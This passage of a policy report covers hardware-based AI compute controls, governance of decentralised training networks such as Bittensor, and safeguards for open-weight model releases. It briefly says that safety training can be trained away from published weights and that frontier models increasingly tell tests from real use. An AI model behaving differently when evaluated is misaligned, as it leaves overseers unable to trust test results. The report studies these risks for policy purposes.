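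1. The factory gives each chip a unique identity. A serial number is the simplest kind. A more secure one could come from tiny, unrepeatable differences between chips, though this needs more research.
2. The registry records the first owner and the chip's location.
3. The seller and the buyer report every later sale, and the owner reports when the chip moves or is scrapped.
4. Inspectors compare a sample of the registered chips with what they find on site. If a chip is missing, they start with its last registered owner.

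Inspectors can check a small sample of chips if they choose it at random. If an owner has secretly sold 1 percent of a large stock, the chance that 300 randomly chosen serial numbers all belong to chips that are still there is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The inspectors would therefore discover the sale about 95 percent of the time. This calculation doesn't apply if the owner chooses which chips to show them.

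Ansari expects a registry to need engineering work but no new science. Owners could register chips they already have, whereas the cluster registration in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement covers only large groups of chips. Smugglers would not register their chips, so the registry would help mainly by showing which chips had disappeared and who had them last.

#### Location verification by signal delay

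No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the sender is nearby.

1. A landmark, a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks that the signature belongs to the registered chip.
4. It converts the time into the greatest possible distance.

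Suppose the round trip takes 10 milliseconds. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km per second, and the signal has to go there and back:

200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip is therefore within 1,000 km of the landmark, and probably much closer, because cables bend and both the network and the chip add delay. If the landmark is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. It could still be in Malaysia or Indonesia, and measurements from other landmarks would narrow this down. A cautious inspector would use the speed of light in a vacuum, 300,000 km per second, in case part of the route is a radio link. That raises the limit to 1,500 km, which still rules out mainland China.

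An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away but can't make it seem closer, as long as the key stays on the chip. If someone extracts the key from a chip in Shenzhen and copies it to a computer in Singapore, the computer can reply as if it were the chip.

Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. In March 2026, however, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, later recalled that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia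 put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

Two weeks later, Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A program on the customer's servers sends data about the chips to a service that Nvidia runs. It works on Hopper chips, such as the H100, and later generations, so it can cover many chips already sold. But *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (TecnoAndroid, 2026) notes that it can cryptographically confirm the identity only of Blackwell and later chips.

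It is unclear how well Nvidia's tracking software locates chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) mentions signal delay, but TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will verify locations during audits. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, a small share of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide. Smugglers won't install it, so it works best alongside a registry that would show which chips should be reporting their location.

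#### Offline licensing

With offline licensing, a chip works at full speed only while it has a valid permit. The owner can deliver the permit as a file, so the chip doesn't need a permanent connection.

1. The manufacturer builds the licensing authority's public key into the chip, which lets the chip recognise the authority's signature.
2. The chip generates a random number, and the owner sends it to the authority with a request for a permit.
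3. If the authority agrees, it signs a permit that contains this number and an allowance of computation. The number prevents the owner from using the same permit twice.
4. The chip checks the signature and adds the allowance to its balance.
5. Every operation reduces the balance. When it reaches zero, the chip stops or slows down.

An allowance of 2.6 × 10²¹ operations would last an H100 about 30 days at full theoretical speed. One proposal that Ansari describes would reduce a chip without a permit to 1 percent of its performance, so a day's work would take 100 days.

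The most detailed design, by Petrie, spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a circuit the chip needs. An attacker would have to defeat many of them. Each block takes up to 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need up to 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. An alternative design puts one guard processor in a tamper-proof casing, which makes it easier to protect but creates a single point of failure.

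Some parts of a chip licensing system already exist. An H100 has a secret key fused into it and can verify that its firmware is genuine, and Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock. But nobody has built a licensing system that would withstand a government with physical access to the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. On that estimate, work started today would take five and a half to eight years to have much effect. Chips already sold could at most receive a weaker version through a firmware update, if their owners installed it.

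#### Limits on fast communication

A communication limit would let a buyer have many chips without being able to combine them into one large cluster.

1. The seller assigns each chip to a fixed group, called a pod.
2. Chips in the same pod identify one another and exchange data at full speed.
3. Any connection to a chip outside the pod stays below a limit. One proposal set this at 1 gigabyte per second.

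Ansari rates limits built into chips as speculative, and no accelerator has them. Owners couldn't add them to existing chips, but a government could limit cluster size through the equipment that connects the chips.

Covenant-72B shows that the proposed limit would barely slow a decentralised run if each peer's eight chips were in one pod. With ordinary data parallelism, each pod would send a full 288-gigabyte gradient after every step. At 1 gigabyte per second, that takes 288 seconds, about seven times as long as the 40 seconds a Covenant peer spent computing each step. But SparseLoCo compresses the update to about 2 gigabytes and sends it only once every 20 minutes. Sending each update would take about two seconds, and downloading 20 such updates would take another 40 seconds.

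A much lower communication limit might work, but it would also obstruct scientific computing and ordinary cloud services. According to Ansari, nobody has published an analysis of where to set it. Communication limits are therefore the least promising of the four mechanisms against decentralised training, which was made possible by methods for coping with slow connections.

| Mechanism | Status in late 2026 | Chips already sold |
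|---|---|---|
| Ownership registry | Customs data are in use, and a registry needs engineering work | Owners can register them, but smuggled chips will be missing |
| Location by signal delay | Feasible in software; Nvidia's tracking tool is in use, though its exact method is unclear | Software can reach Hopper and later chips if the owner installs it |
| Offline licensing | Designs, with some parts in commercial chips | Only a weaker firmware version |
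| Communication limits | No accelerator has one | Only limits on outside networking equipment |

### What this means for an open network

A protocol may be open to anyone, but Covenant-72B required eight B200s per peer, so only those who could get the chips could take part. Under the rules of late 2026, nobody can lawfully ship B200s to a peer in China. A Brazilian company that wants its own B200s needs a supplier with an American licence, but an American company in Brazil does not. These limits on who can get B200s come from the chip market and the governments that regulate it, not from the Covenant team.

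A peer can also rent its chips, in which case the cloud provider controls access to them. The new limit on remote access would hardly affect a network of Covenant's size. Twenty peers with eight B200s each have the speed of about 360 H100s, just under half the limit. A similar run with a little over 40 peers would exceed it if a Chinese company had commissioned the work and the authorities treated the peers' sites as linked. It is debatable whether the run would meet either condition. Independent owners who train copies of one model share a workload, but they don't operate as one business. And if the finished model is free for everyone, it is hard to identify the company for which they provided the compute.

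Offline licensing could stop a network that has no central coordinator. If a peer's chips were slowed to 1 percent of normal speed for lack of a permit, the peer would need about 33 hours for the 20 minutes of training in each Covenant round and would miss every deadline. But the authority would have to know which chips were taking part, or else refuse permits to many owners who were not involved. Counting a chip's operations does not show whether it is working on a forbidden model. Chips that could prove what they compute would solve this problem, but the H100's protected mode does not yet cover jobs that run on several chips, let alone chips on different continents.

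#### Older and mixed hardware

Restrictions on the newest chips matter less if a network can use others. Decoupled DiLoCo, pipelines and asynchronous reinforcement learning all work with slower or smaller machines. A project using these methods can replace scarce B200s with H100s that their owners bought years ago and that new export licences do not affect.

Replacing advanced chips with mixed and older hardware gets harder as models grow. At its peak, Folding@home had the computing power of only about 2,500 H100s, and a training network would have to keep its home computers connected as well as running. Mixed and older hardware can therefore let many more people do modest training runs, but the largest runs will probably still need the chips that governments control.

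#### Compute without decisions or copies

By halving a project's chip supply, a government can make it train a smaller model, take longer or serve fewer users, but it can't change who chooses the training data or who can veto a release. BLOOM's researchers would have had the same working groups on a smaller supercomputer, and a company that decides everything alone will still do so with fewer chips. If members of a jointly governed project lose their hardware, they keep whatever votes the project's rules gave them.

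Chip controls also cannot remove a model that already exists. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 accelerators, but a few can run it. Cutting off new chips limits how many people a copy can serve.

American export law now reflects this division more sharply. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have put certain model weights under export control as well as chips, but the government never enforced it. The November 2026 rule extended control to rented chips and removed the entry for model weights.

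### Is AI compute special enough to control?

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, objects that AI compute is ordinary distributed computing. The processors, networks, data and software behind a language model also serve many other purposes. If that is right, a government that tries to control AI through its hardware will end up regulating computing in general.

Ansari's review offers some support for this. Power use alone doesn't show whether a data centre is training AI or running climate models or financial simulations. Classifiers that also use network traffic and chip activity have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but in tests where nobody tried to deceive them. Even 95 percent could be too low. If one job in a hundred is the kind a regulator wants to find, and the classifier is wrong about 5 percent of those jobs and 5 percent of the rest, it will raise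 about five false alarms for every job it finds.

The usual reply to Mueller's objection is that a government can supervise the few plants that make advanced accelerators without inspecting every office server. This holds for large training runs, which need such chips in quantity, but not for models that people can train or run on ordinary graphics cards. Controlling those models would mean controlling general-purpose computers, as Mueller argues.

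The reply also depends on chip production staying concentrated. Barnett thinks a new way of making chips without huge factories is unlikely in the near term, because manufacturing processes take decades to mature. A second supply chain could emerge sooner. China has been holding back imports of the H200 to help its own chip makers, and American export controls give Chinese buyers another reason to support those companies. Ansari warns that the more ambitious mechanisms may take about as long to develop as the concentration lasts. If so, they would be ready only around the time buyers gained an alternative.

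### The dangers of a strong gate

Whoever can withhold chips has power over everyone who needs them. Export licences already give the American government some of this power, and a remote off-switch would give it much more, because it could disable chips that a foreign company had already bought. Ansari thinks many states would find this unacceptable. They might instead buy less capable chips from a supplier that can't switch them off, which would erode the concentration of supply that chip controls depend on.

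Licensing can also strengthen large companies. A cloud provider with a legal department can investigate its customers and report monthly to the Commerce Department more easily than a small server owner can. If small owners drop out, a decentralised project has to rent from the large companies it was meant to avoid. Fleet Intelligence adds another kind of concentration, since Nvidia both sells the chips and runs the service that collects information about them.

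One proposed remedy, for which no prototype exists, is to require several governments to approve a permit. If all of them must agree, each can veto permits for everyone's chips. If a majority is enough, a bloc of allies can deny permits to a rival. The designers would also have to decide what happens when a government doesn't reply.

The gate itself would be a target for attackers. Someone who stole the authority's signing key could issue permits to anyone, and an attacker who blocked renewals could disable the chips of companies that had broken no rule. Some designs permanently destroy a chip when they detect tampering, so a faulty sensor could ruin expensive hardware. Researchers have also repeatedly broken SGX, Intel's protected area inside ordinary processors, with attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt.

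Ansari proposes making tampering detectable by inspectors, as in nuclear inspections, instead of trying to build chips that nobody can break. This standard is more realistic, and it favours registries and random inspections over off-switches. A stolen registry password might expose trade secrets or let someone falsify records, but it wouldn't turn off a data centre.

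## Who makes the decisions about a jointly trained model

Whatever hardware a shared project can get, somebody has to settle at least six matters:

- which changes to the training code take effect, and which changes to the software of any network the project runs on
- what data the model learns from
- when to start, pause, restart or abandon a run
- how to divide the rewards
- which safety tests the model must pass, and what happens if it fails one
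- whether to release the weights, and under which licence

In an ordinary company, managers make all six decisions. In a shared project, contributors may have a say in only one. In the Covenant-72B run, for example, validators' scores determined the peers' pay, but the Covenant team chose the data and schedule.

### Votes, keys, foundations and owners

Many blockchain projects let token holders vote on proposals, with one vote per token. An organisation that works this way is called a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO). A program on the blockchain counts the votes and can carry out the result itself, for example by paying money out of a common fund. Holders who don't want to keep up with every proposal can delegate their votes to someone else.

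Weighting votes by tokens favours the rich. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) measured the concentration of voting power in five large DAOs using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has nearly everything. The coefficient was above 0.94 in all five. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) reports that voters who each held more than 5 percent of the vote on a proposal together controlled 76.2 percent of the voting power.

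Voting rules cause some of the concentration of power in DAOs. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, 2026) finds that registering tokens, staking them and delegating votes all concentrate power, although DAOs introduced these steps to improve security or participation. Registration and staking probably have this effect because they require extra effort before tokens count, and people with few tokens have the least reason to make that effort. Delegation gives a few delegates the votes of many small holders.

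*Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) explains that ownership figures can also make a DAO look more decentralised than it is, because many holders never vote. If holders vote with only 10 percent of all tokens, someone voting with 6 percent of the total outvotes everyone else.

Projects often leave urgent or technical decisions to a multisig, an account that several people hold keys to. In a 2-of-3 multisig, any action needs signatures from two of the three key holders. This protects the project if one key is lost or stolen. It gives much less protection if two holders take instructions from the same person or sign whatever they receive.

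Most projects also have a foundation, a legal body that employs developers and may run some of the computers. Whoever registers a task or training run on the network usually owns it and sets its rules. One network can use all these arrangements at once, so counting its token holders isn't enough to tell who can change the code.

### Who runs Bittensor

Bittensor, the network behind the Covenant run, had 128 active subnets in March 2026, each with up to 256 participants, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026). All the subnets depend on one blockchain, which very few people control. According to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*, the Rao Foundation operates the approved computers that add blocks to the chain. Only the "triumvirate", a multisig that needs two of its three members to sign, can pause the chain or upgrade its software. Its members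 are employees of the Opentensor Foundation, which has not disclosed their names. An upgrade can rewrite the rules for every subnet, including how the network creates and divides tokens.

Under the rules in Bittensor's *Governance* (2024), the triumvirate wrote proposals and a senate, which couldn't make its own, had to approve them by a majority. The senate had twelve seats, open to validators with more than 2 percent of the network's stake. TAO Daily's *Is Bittensor Actually Decentralized?* describes the senate as less effective than it should be. By July 2026 the senate no longer existed. Bittensor's *Governance* notes that developers had removed its voting function from the chain's software, leaving no on-chain voting.

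People who hold TAO, Bittensor's main token, influence how the network distributes money. Until February 2025, the 64 largest validators decided how much of the new TAO each subnet received. Since then, each subnet has had its own token, called alpha, which people buy by staking TAO in the subnet's pool. Demand for that token determines the subnet's share of new TAO. But Blockworks confirms that staking gives nobody a vote on upgrades.

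A subnet's owner defines the task and how validators score it. Owners long received a fixed 18 percent of the subnet's new tokens, but an October 2026 upgrade described in Bittensor's *Releases* lets them change the split once a week. The owner can now take up to 33 percent if miners (Bittensor's name for those who do the work, such as Covenant's peers) get at least 33 percent. An owner can therefore nearly double the old share without asking the miners, who can only accept the change or leave.

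Stake is also distributed very unequally within subnets. Lui and Sun's finding that the richest 1 percent of wallets held 90 percent overstates this somewhat, because miners need little stake to do their work. But among validators alone, the richest 1 percent held 66 percent in the median subnet. Stake was less concentrated in older subnets and in those with more participants. Lui and Sun propose capping each wallet's stake at the level of the 88th percentile. In their data, the cap raised the number of wallets needed for a majority, but a rich holder could evade it by splitting stake among many wallets.

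Even if stake were distributed equally, the triumvirate would still be in charge of upgrades. In its documentation from February 2026, two months before the dispute with Covenant, Bittensor called this a "centralized model" that had helped the network get started, and accepted that the model had to change.

### How Psyche differs

Nous Research, an American AI company, runs a comparable project called Psyche. It coordinates training through a program on Solana, a general-purpose blockchain that Nous doesn't control. The program keeps the list of participants and moves the run from one phase to the next, while selected participants, called witnesses, confirm which updates have arrived. Nous therefore doesn't need its own central server to coordinate training.

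But each run still has a creator, who sets the model's design, the source of the data and the minimum number of participants. The creator can also pause the run and restrict who joins. Nous made these choices for Consilience, the 40-billion-weight model it used to launch the network in May 2025. Two key holders can pause the whole of Bittensor, whereas nobody at Nous can pause Solana. Control over the model itself differs less, since the creator of a Psyche run has much the same powers as the Covenant team had over its run.

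### The dispute of April 2026

Jacob Steeves co-founded Bittensor in 2019 and led the Opentensor Foundation until February 2026. He has since worked as a core developer at the Rao Foundation. Sam Dare, a former colleague of his at Opentensor, founded Covenant AI, which ran three subnets, including the one that trained Covenant-72B.

On 9 April 2026, a month after the Covenant-72B results appeared, Dare announced that Covenant was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that he accused Steeves of controlling the triumvirate, making changes without consensus and punishing Covenant. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours. The Defiant's *TAO Tanks 20% as Major Subnet Developer Accuses Bittensor Founder* puts the low near $253, a drop of about 25 percent that erased close to $900 million of market value.

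Steeves replied to the specific accusations the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). "Emissions" are newly created tokens that the network pays out.

| Dare's allegation | Steeves's reply | What is established |
|---|---|---|
| Steeves suspended emissions to Covenant's subnets | He had no such ability, but he sold some of his tokens in these subnets, which affected emissions as any sale does | He sold tokens. Bittensor announced a switch for cutting off a subnet's TAO only in May |
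| He took away the team's power to moderate its channels | He temporarily stopped Dare from deleting criticism, then restored the ability | He intervened. The two men disagree about how far and why |
| He shut down Covenant's infrastructure on his own authority | He didn't know what this referred to | Nothing either way |
| He timed large token sales to put pressure on Covenant | The sales were under 1 percent of what he had invested in Dare's teams | He sold tokens. Their purpose is disputed |
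| He controls the triumvirate | No reply | Two key holders can upgrade the chain without a vote. Who directs them is not public |

Both men may be partly right about the emissions. When someone sells a subnet's tokens, TAO leaves the subnet's pool, and the network assigns the subnet less new TAO. A large holder can therefore reduce a subnet's income by selling, without any special privilege. Own Your Mind, a site that rates crypto projects, reports that the Opentensor Foundation had earlier used its stake to push down the price of another subnet's token by 98 percent. Steeves said he sold because Covenant's subnets were not running and were destroying nearly all the tokens meant for miners. If so, he had an ordinary investor's reason to sell, though he must have known a sale by the co-founder would attract attention.

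In April Steeves had said that he couldn't suspend emissions, but in May he announced that the network would start blocking them to certain subnets, as TAO Daily's *Bittensor Will Start Blocking Emissions on Bad-Actor Subnets Next Week* reported. The targets, to be decided case by case, included abandoned subnets and those that destroyed all their miners' tokens with no plan to resume work, which is similar to how he had described Covenant's subnets in April. Bittensor's *subnet_emission_enabled* explains that only the holders of the chain's master key, not a subnet's owner, can switch its emissions on or off. When emissions are off, miners and validators still receive the subnet's own tokens, but no new TAO flows into the pool that gives those tokens their value. Steeves called the measure temporary, but it gave the triumvirate a power much like the one he had denied having. Since two keys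 are enough for an upgrade, the triumvirate could have added the switch at any time.

Tao Papers, a website that appeared on the same day as Dare's statement, made a more serious allegation. According to Unchained, the site claimed that 38 of 41 network upgrades between 2023 and 2026 came from infrastructure under Steeves's control, and that the other key holders added their signatures within minutes. Unchained did not verify this. If the claim is true, the second signature looks like a formality. It would not quite prove that Steeves controlled the other key holders, because a lead developer normally prepares most upgrades and colleagues may review them in private before signing.

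Other people on the network took Steeves's side. Will Squires, whose company runs three subnets, said Steeves had funded Covenant's main subnet and hired its first team members (TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit*). Siam Kidd, who manages a fund that invests in Bittensor, told CryptoSlate the quarrel began when Dare deleted critical messages in a chat channel. Both men had money at stake in the network's reputation.

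Dare had money at stake as well. Sapho Report's *Covenant exits Bittensor* says that as he left, he sold tokens of Covenant's three subnets worth 37,000 TAO, or roughly $10 million at that day's price of about $270. Some other accounts say that he sold 37,000 TAO itself. The sale hurt people who had invested in those subnets, and it makes his complaint about Steeves's token sales look selective. It does not affect whether two undisclosed key holders could change the network's rules. Covenant kept earning income after the exit because the network had no way to replace a subnet's owner. TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade* reports that the owner's key went on collecting 18 percent of emissions.

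### What changed afterwards

Steeves responded with a proposal called the Conviction Mechanism, which BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) dates to 20 April. It lets committed investors take over a subnet from its owner. According to Index.vn's *Bittensor plots recovery after internal drama crashes TAO token*, Steeves said that Dare himself had worked on locked stake, the idea behind the proposal, before leaving the Opentensor Foundation.

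Anyone can lock a subnet's tokens and build up a score called conviction. Arbos (2026), in *The V431 Upgrade*, describes how it grows. For a lock that the holder doesn't wind down, conviction after *t* days is

conviction = locked tokens × (1 − e^(−t/43))

so it reaches 63 percent of the locked amount after 43 days and 86 percent after 86 days. From July 2026 the subnet passed to the key with the most conviction once the subnet was a year old and all its lockers together had conviction above 10 percent of its tokens. In August, after an accounting change had made takeovers cheaper by accident, Bittensor tightened the rule. The challenger's key alone must now exceed 18 percent of the eligible tokens, which excludes those that the network owns or has destroyed.

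If a challenger locks 25 percent of the eligible tokens, their conviction passes 18 percent after about 55 days, when 1 − e^(−t/43) = 0.72. An owner's conviction counts in full immediately, so the owner can watch the challenge grow on the public blockchain and lock more tokens on the last day. Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026) calculates a median takeover cost of 3,915 TAO across the 88 subnets old enough to be taken over. For 21 of them, a challenger could not buy enough tokens from the pool in one purchase at any price. On all 88, the owner had the most conviction.

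The mechanism could remove an owner who has abandoned a project, which was the problem after Covenant left, but an owner who is present and has money is almost safe from removal. TAO Daily's *What Const Said About Conviction in Yesterday's Novelty Search* reports critics' objections that founders shouldn't have to lock up tokens to keep their own projects and that the rule will drive them away. The burden seems smaller than this suggests, since an owner needs to lock tokens only when a challenger appears.

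None of this addresses Dare's main complaint. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* (2026) points out that conviction gives investors leverage over who owns a subnet but none over the network's code. A separate plan, begun before the dispute, covers upgrades. TAO Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input* describes months of drafting with little community participation. Taostats' *Governance* (2026) and Bittensor's documentation set out the procedure.

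1. One of about 20 appointed proposers submits a change.
2. The triumvirate has seven days to act. Two votes in favour send the proposal on. Two votes against, or no decision in time, reject it.
3. Up to 32 reviewers then have one to two days to vote. Half the seats go to the owners of leading subnets and half to the validators with the most stake on the root network, which sits above the subnets.
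4. If at least 75 percent vote in favour, the change takes effect at once. If at least 51 percent vote against, it fails. Otherwise it takes effect when the time runs out.

The triumvirate could no longer push an upgrade through against determined opposition, but it could still block anything. Silence counts as consent, so with all the seats filled, 17 reviewers would have to object within two days to stop a change. That is a demanding requirement, given how few token holders usually vote.

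In a roadmap in May, Steeves promised the new system for the summer and planned to dissolve the Opentensor Foundation (TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*). Rao Foundation's *Runtime 452 (proposed)* shows that an upgrade was still waiting for the triumvirate's signatures at the end of August, and Bittensor's list of releases up to mid-November records no launch. In a later roadmap, Steeves aims for full decentralisation by about December 2027.

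### BLOOM and Apertus

BLOOM was trained on a single supercomputer, but the working groups of BigScience, a collaboration started by the company Hugging Face, made the decisions. France's public computing agencies supplied the supercomputer, and the training used 384 of its Nvidia A100 chips for about three and a half months.

The choice of languages shows how participants could gain a say over the data by doing the work, without owning chips or tokens. Le Scao and colleagues describe how the organisers began with eight of the most widely spoken languages and recruited fluent speakers to help with the data. On the advice of researchers from the communities concerned, they widened Swahili to the Niger-Congo family and Hindi and Urdu to a broader group of Indian languages. They then let any three participants fluent in another language add it, provided the three agreed to select its sources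 and guide its processing. The final model covered 46 human languages.

The collaboration settled the licence in a similar way. It first agreed on an ethical charter. Its legal and ethics specialists then drafted 13 restrictions on use, based on the charter and the model's known limitations. One forbids using the model to give medical advice. The collaboration released the code under an ordinary open-source licence without these restrictions.

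Registering for the BLOOM project gave people access to its discussions but not a binding vote, and many of the 1,200 or so who registered probably contributed little. The French agencies that supplied the compute also had influence, because their grant of about a million hours of chip time limited how large a model the researchers could consider. But the grant did not give the agencies control of the data or the licence, and they left those decisions to the researchers.

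Apertus, a more recent public model, spreads decisions less widely. Switzerland's two federal technical universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, trained it on the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre's Alps machine and released it with the centre in September 2025. The universities published the weights of both versions, which have 8 and 70 billion weights, under the Apache licence, along with the training code and the means to reconstruct the data. They excluded from the training data any websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, and applied those opt-outs to older collections of web pages too.

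Swiss residents have indirect control over Apertus, although they did not vote on the choices behind it, because public institutions made those choices with public money and documented them in enough detail for outsiders to object. Apertus has fewer decision-makers than BLOOM had, but they are clearly identified, unlike the members of Bittensor's triumvirate.

### Does pooling compute counter concentrated power?

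Supporters of decentralised training say it stops a few rich companies from deciding which AI models exist. If only those companies can afford a large data centre, everyone else depends on what they choose to sell or publish. A network that pools thousands of smaller machines could train a model that none of these companies wanted to make. Covenant-72B gives this argument some support, since probably none of the peers that trained it would have done so alone.

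The argument shows that more organisations could train models, but not that the people who contribute hardware would gain any power. A peer that rents its chips to a training run is much like a landlord who rents a building to a newspaper and has no say in the editorials. Pooled compute spreads power among contributors only if they share in the decisions, own something that gives them control, or have a practical right to leave and take the model with them.

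Covenant's peers had no formal say in decisions about the model. They earned tokens, which gave them ownership of the network's currency but not of Covenant-72B. Holding tokens could even leave a peer worse off. When Covenant left, everyone who held TAO suffered from a decision they had no part in.

The peers did have a right to leave with their complete copies of the model. Defenders of open networks regard this as the real check on those in charge. People who dislike how a project is run can fork it, which means copying everything and continuing under new management. Leaders who know this have a reason to treat contributors well, even if contributors never vote.

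The strength of this check depends on what dissatisfied contributors can take when they leave. Weights and code are easy to copy, and Bittensor's own software is open source. After Covenant's exit, BlockEden.xyz observed that others could recover Covenant's training system from public code, and miners began organising to keep the three subnets going. That is good evidence that one team's departure need not destroy a project. BlockEden.xyz suggests that it also supports Bittensor's claim to be decentralised, but being able to replace a subnet's team doesn't mean being able to replace the triumvirate.

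The chips are much harder to take along, because each owner has to decide to move. A peer with eight B200s processed about 11.8 million tokens in 20 minutes, so it would have needed about three and a half years to process Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion tokens alone, or about 21 months if it had left with the half-trained model. To finish in reasonable time, it would have needed many other peers to join it. They would have lost their income in TAO unless the new project could pay them, and a new token starts with no buyers. The right to fork is therefore weaker during training, when decisions about data and safety tests still matter most, than after the model is finished.

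People who contributed nothing to BLOOM or Apertus have the same right to fork them as contributors do, because the weights are published. A pipeline contributor who holds only a few layers can't fork the model alone unless the project publishes the rest. If a network of volunteers trained a model this way and kept the complete weights private, its compute would be decentralised, but its contributors would have less power than someone who downloads Apertus.

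A project that wanted its peers to have power as well as income could publish its weights, data and code throughout training, so that a group could leave at any point without starting over. It could also let peers vote on the data and the conditions for release. Bittensor's planned reform doesn't go that far, since its 32 review seats are for subnet owners and validators, with none for the miners who supply the computing.

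## What can still be controlled after model weights are published

A project that publishes its weights lets contributors leave with a working model, but it can't take the model back, whereas a developer can still open a closed model later. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) set out what a developer can do about this before release and who can still act afterwards. They aren't neutral, since three of them work for Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models.

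### From upload to application

Several parties usually handle a published model. The developer uploads the weights to a repository, a website that stores models for others to download. Someone downloads them, perhaps modifies them, and hosts the result, which means running it on a server that answers requests. An application, such as a chatbot or a coding tool, then sends its users' requests to that server.

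| Step | Who can refuse | Who can monitor | What happens to existing copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | The developer or the repository | The repository sees the files and the uploader's account | Deleting the files only stops new downloads from that site |
| Download | The repository, if it requires an account or approval | The repository can record who downloads | They stay on the downloader's disk |
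| Modification | Nobody, on the downloader's own hardware | Nobody, unless the downloader publishes the result | An update reaches only those who install it |
| Hosting | The host, or the cloud company that rents it the chips | The host can read requests and answers | The host can withdraw or update its own copy |
| Application | The application's operator | The operator sees what its users do | The operator can switch to another model |

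The developer appears only in the first row. If it also runs a hosting service or an application, it controls only that copy of the model, like any other host.

Keeping a copy of published weights is easy. Barnett estimates that the weights of the top open models take up around 1 terabyte, which fits on one ordinary disk and takes about 22 hours to download at 100 megabits per second. Barnett also points out that nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model is gone. Even a developer that never publishes a model makes many copies during training, on different chips and in saved checkpoints, and couldn't convince a rival government that it had deleted them all.

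A less obvious loss is control over updates. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can correct a flaw for all its users at once. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch to it. Tse and colleagues warn that many applications now depend on the same few open models, so one uncorrected flaw could cause failures in all of them.

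Anyone who has the weights can train a model's safeguards away. A company that adapts a model for a harmless purpose can also weaken its safety training without noticing. And one skilled team can upload a modified version, giving a model without safeguards to many people who couldn't have made it themselves.

What a developer can still control after its weights are published doesn't depend on how it trained the model. In February 2023 Meta released its first LLaMA models to approved researchers only. About a week later someone put the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta could ask websites to remove copies, but it couldn't remove the ones on people's own machines. Meta had trained the models on chips it owned and fully controlled, but it lost control of the weights as completely as BLOOM's developers, who gave it up on purpose.

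Covenant-72B differs from these models mainly in that its peers had complete copies of the weights before the release. A network can avoid this by splitting the weights so that no peer holds them all, but that protection also ends when the network publishes the weights.

### Testing and staged access before release

The developer of a closed model can rely partly on filters, usage limits and the power to close accounts. These controls disappear when the weights are public, so Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by what a skilled and well-funded group could turn it into. They would also set the danger threshold lower, because an ability that is tolerable in a closed model, where the developer can watch for abuse, may be too risky in an open one.

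Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI ran a test of this kind by training versions of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). These versions scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, and added little to what other open models could already do. OpenAI took these results into account when it decided to publish.

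Such a test can more easily show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, because outsiders may later find better training methods or connect the model to tools that the developer didn't try. Tse and colleagues add that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes the results less reliable. They want developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever the training data, design or form of release changes materially.

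Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones according to the remaining risk. A developer may publish a green model with ordinary documentation. They recommend restricted or staged access for yellow models, and say that developers should suspend the release of red ones.

Z.AI used staged access for GLM-5.3 in August 2026, citing risks from abilities that serve both attack and defence. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. More users then got access, including through an API, a connection that lets other software use a model on the developer's servers. Z.AI published the full weights after completing its safety evaluations. Staged access gives defenders time to prepare and lets the developer stop the release if a partner finds something alarming. Tse and colleagues don't report what the partners found or whether Z.AI changed anything in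 response, so it is hard to tell how much the delay achieved.

Restricting access to approved users can also fail, as it did with LLaMA. Barnett thinks authorities might still contain weights that only a limited group has received, but verifying that nobody had made further copies would be extremely difficult. An API avoids this problem because the weights stay on the developer's servers.

### Filtering the training data

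Many safeguards work by training a finished model to refuse certain requests, although it still has the knowledge to answer them. A developer can instead remove the relevant text before training, so the model never acquires that knowledge.

#### Deep Ignorance

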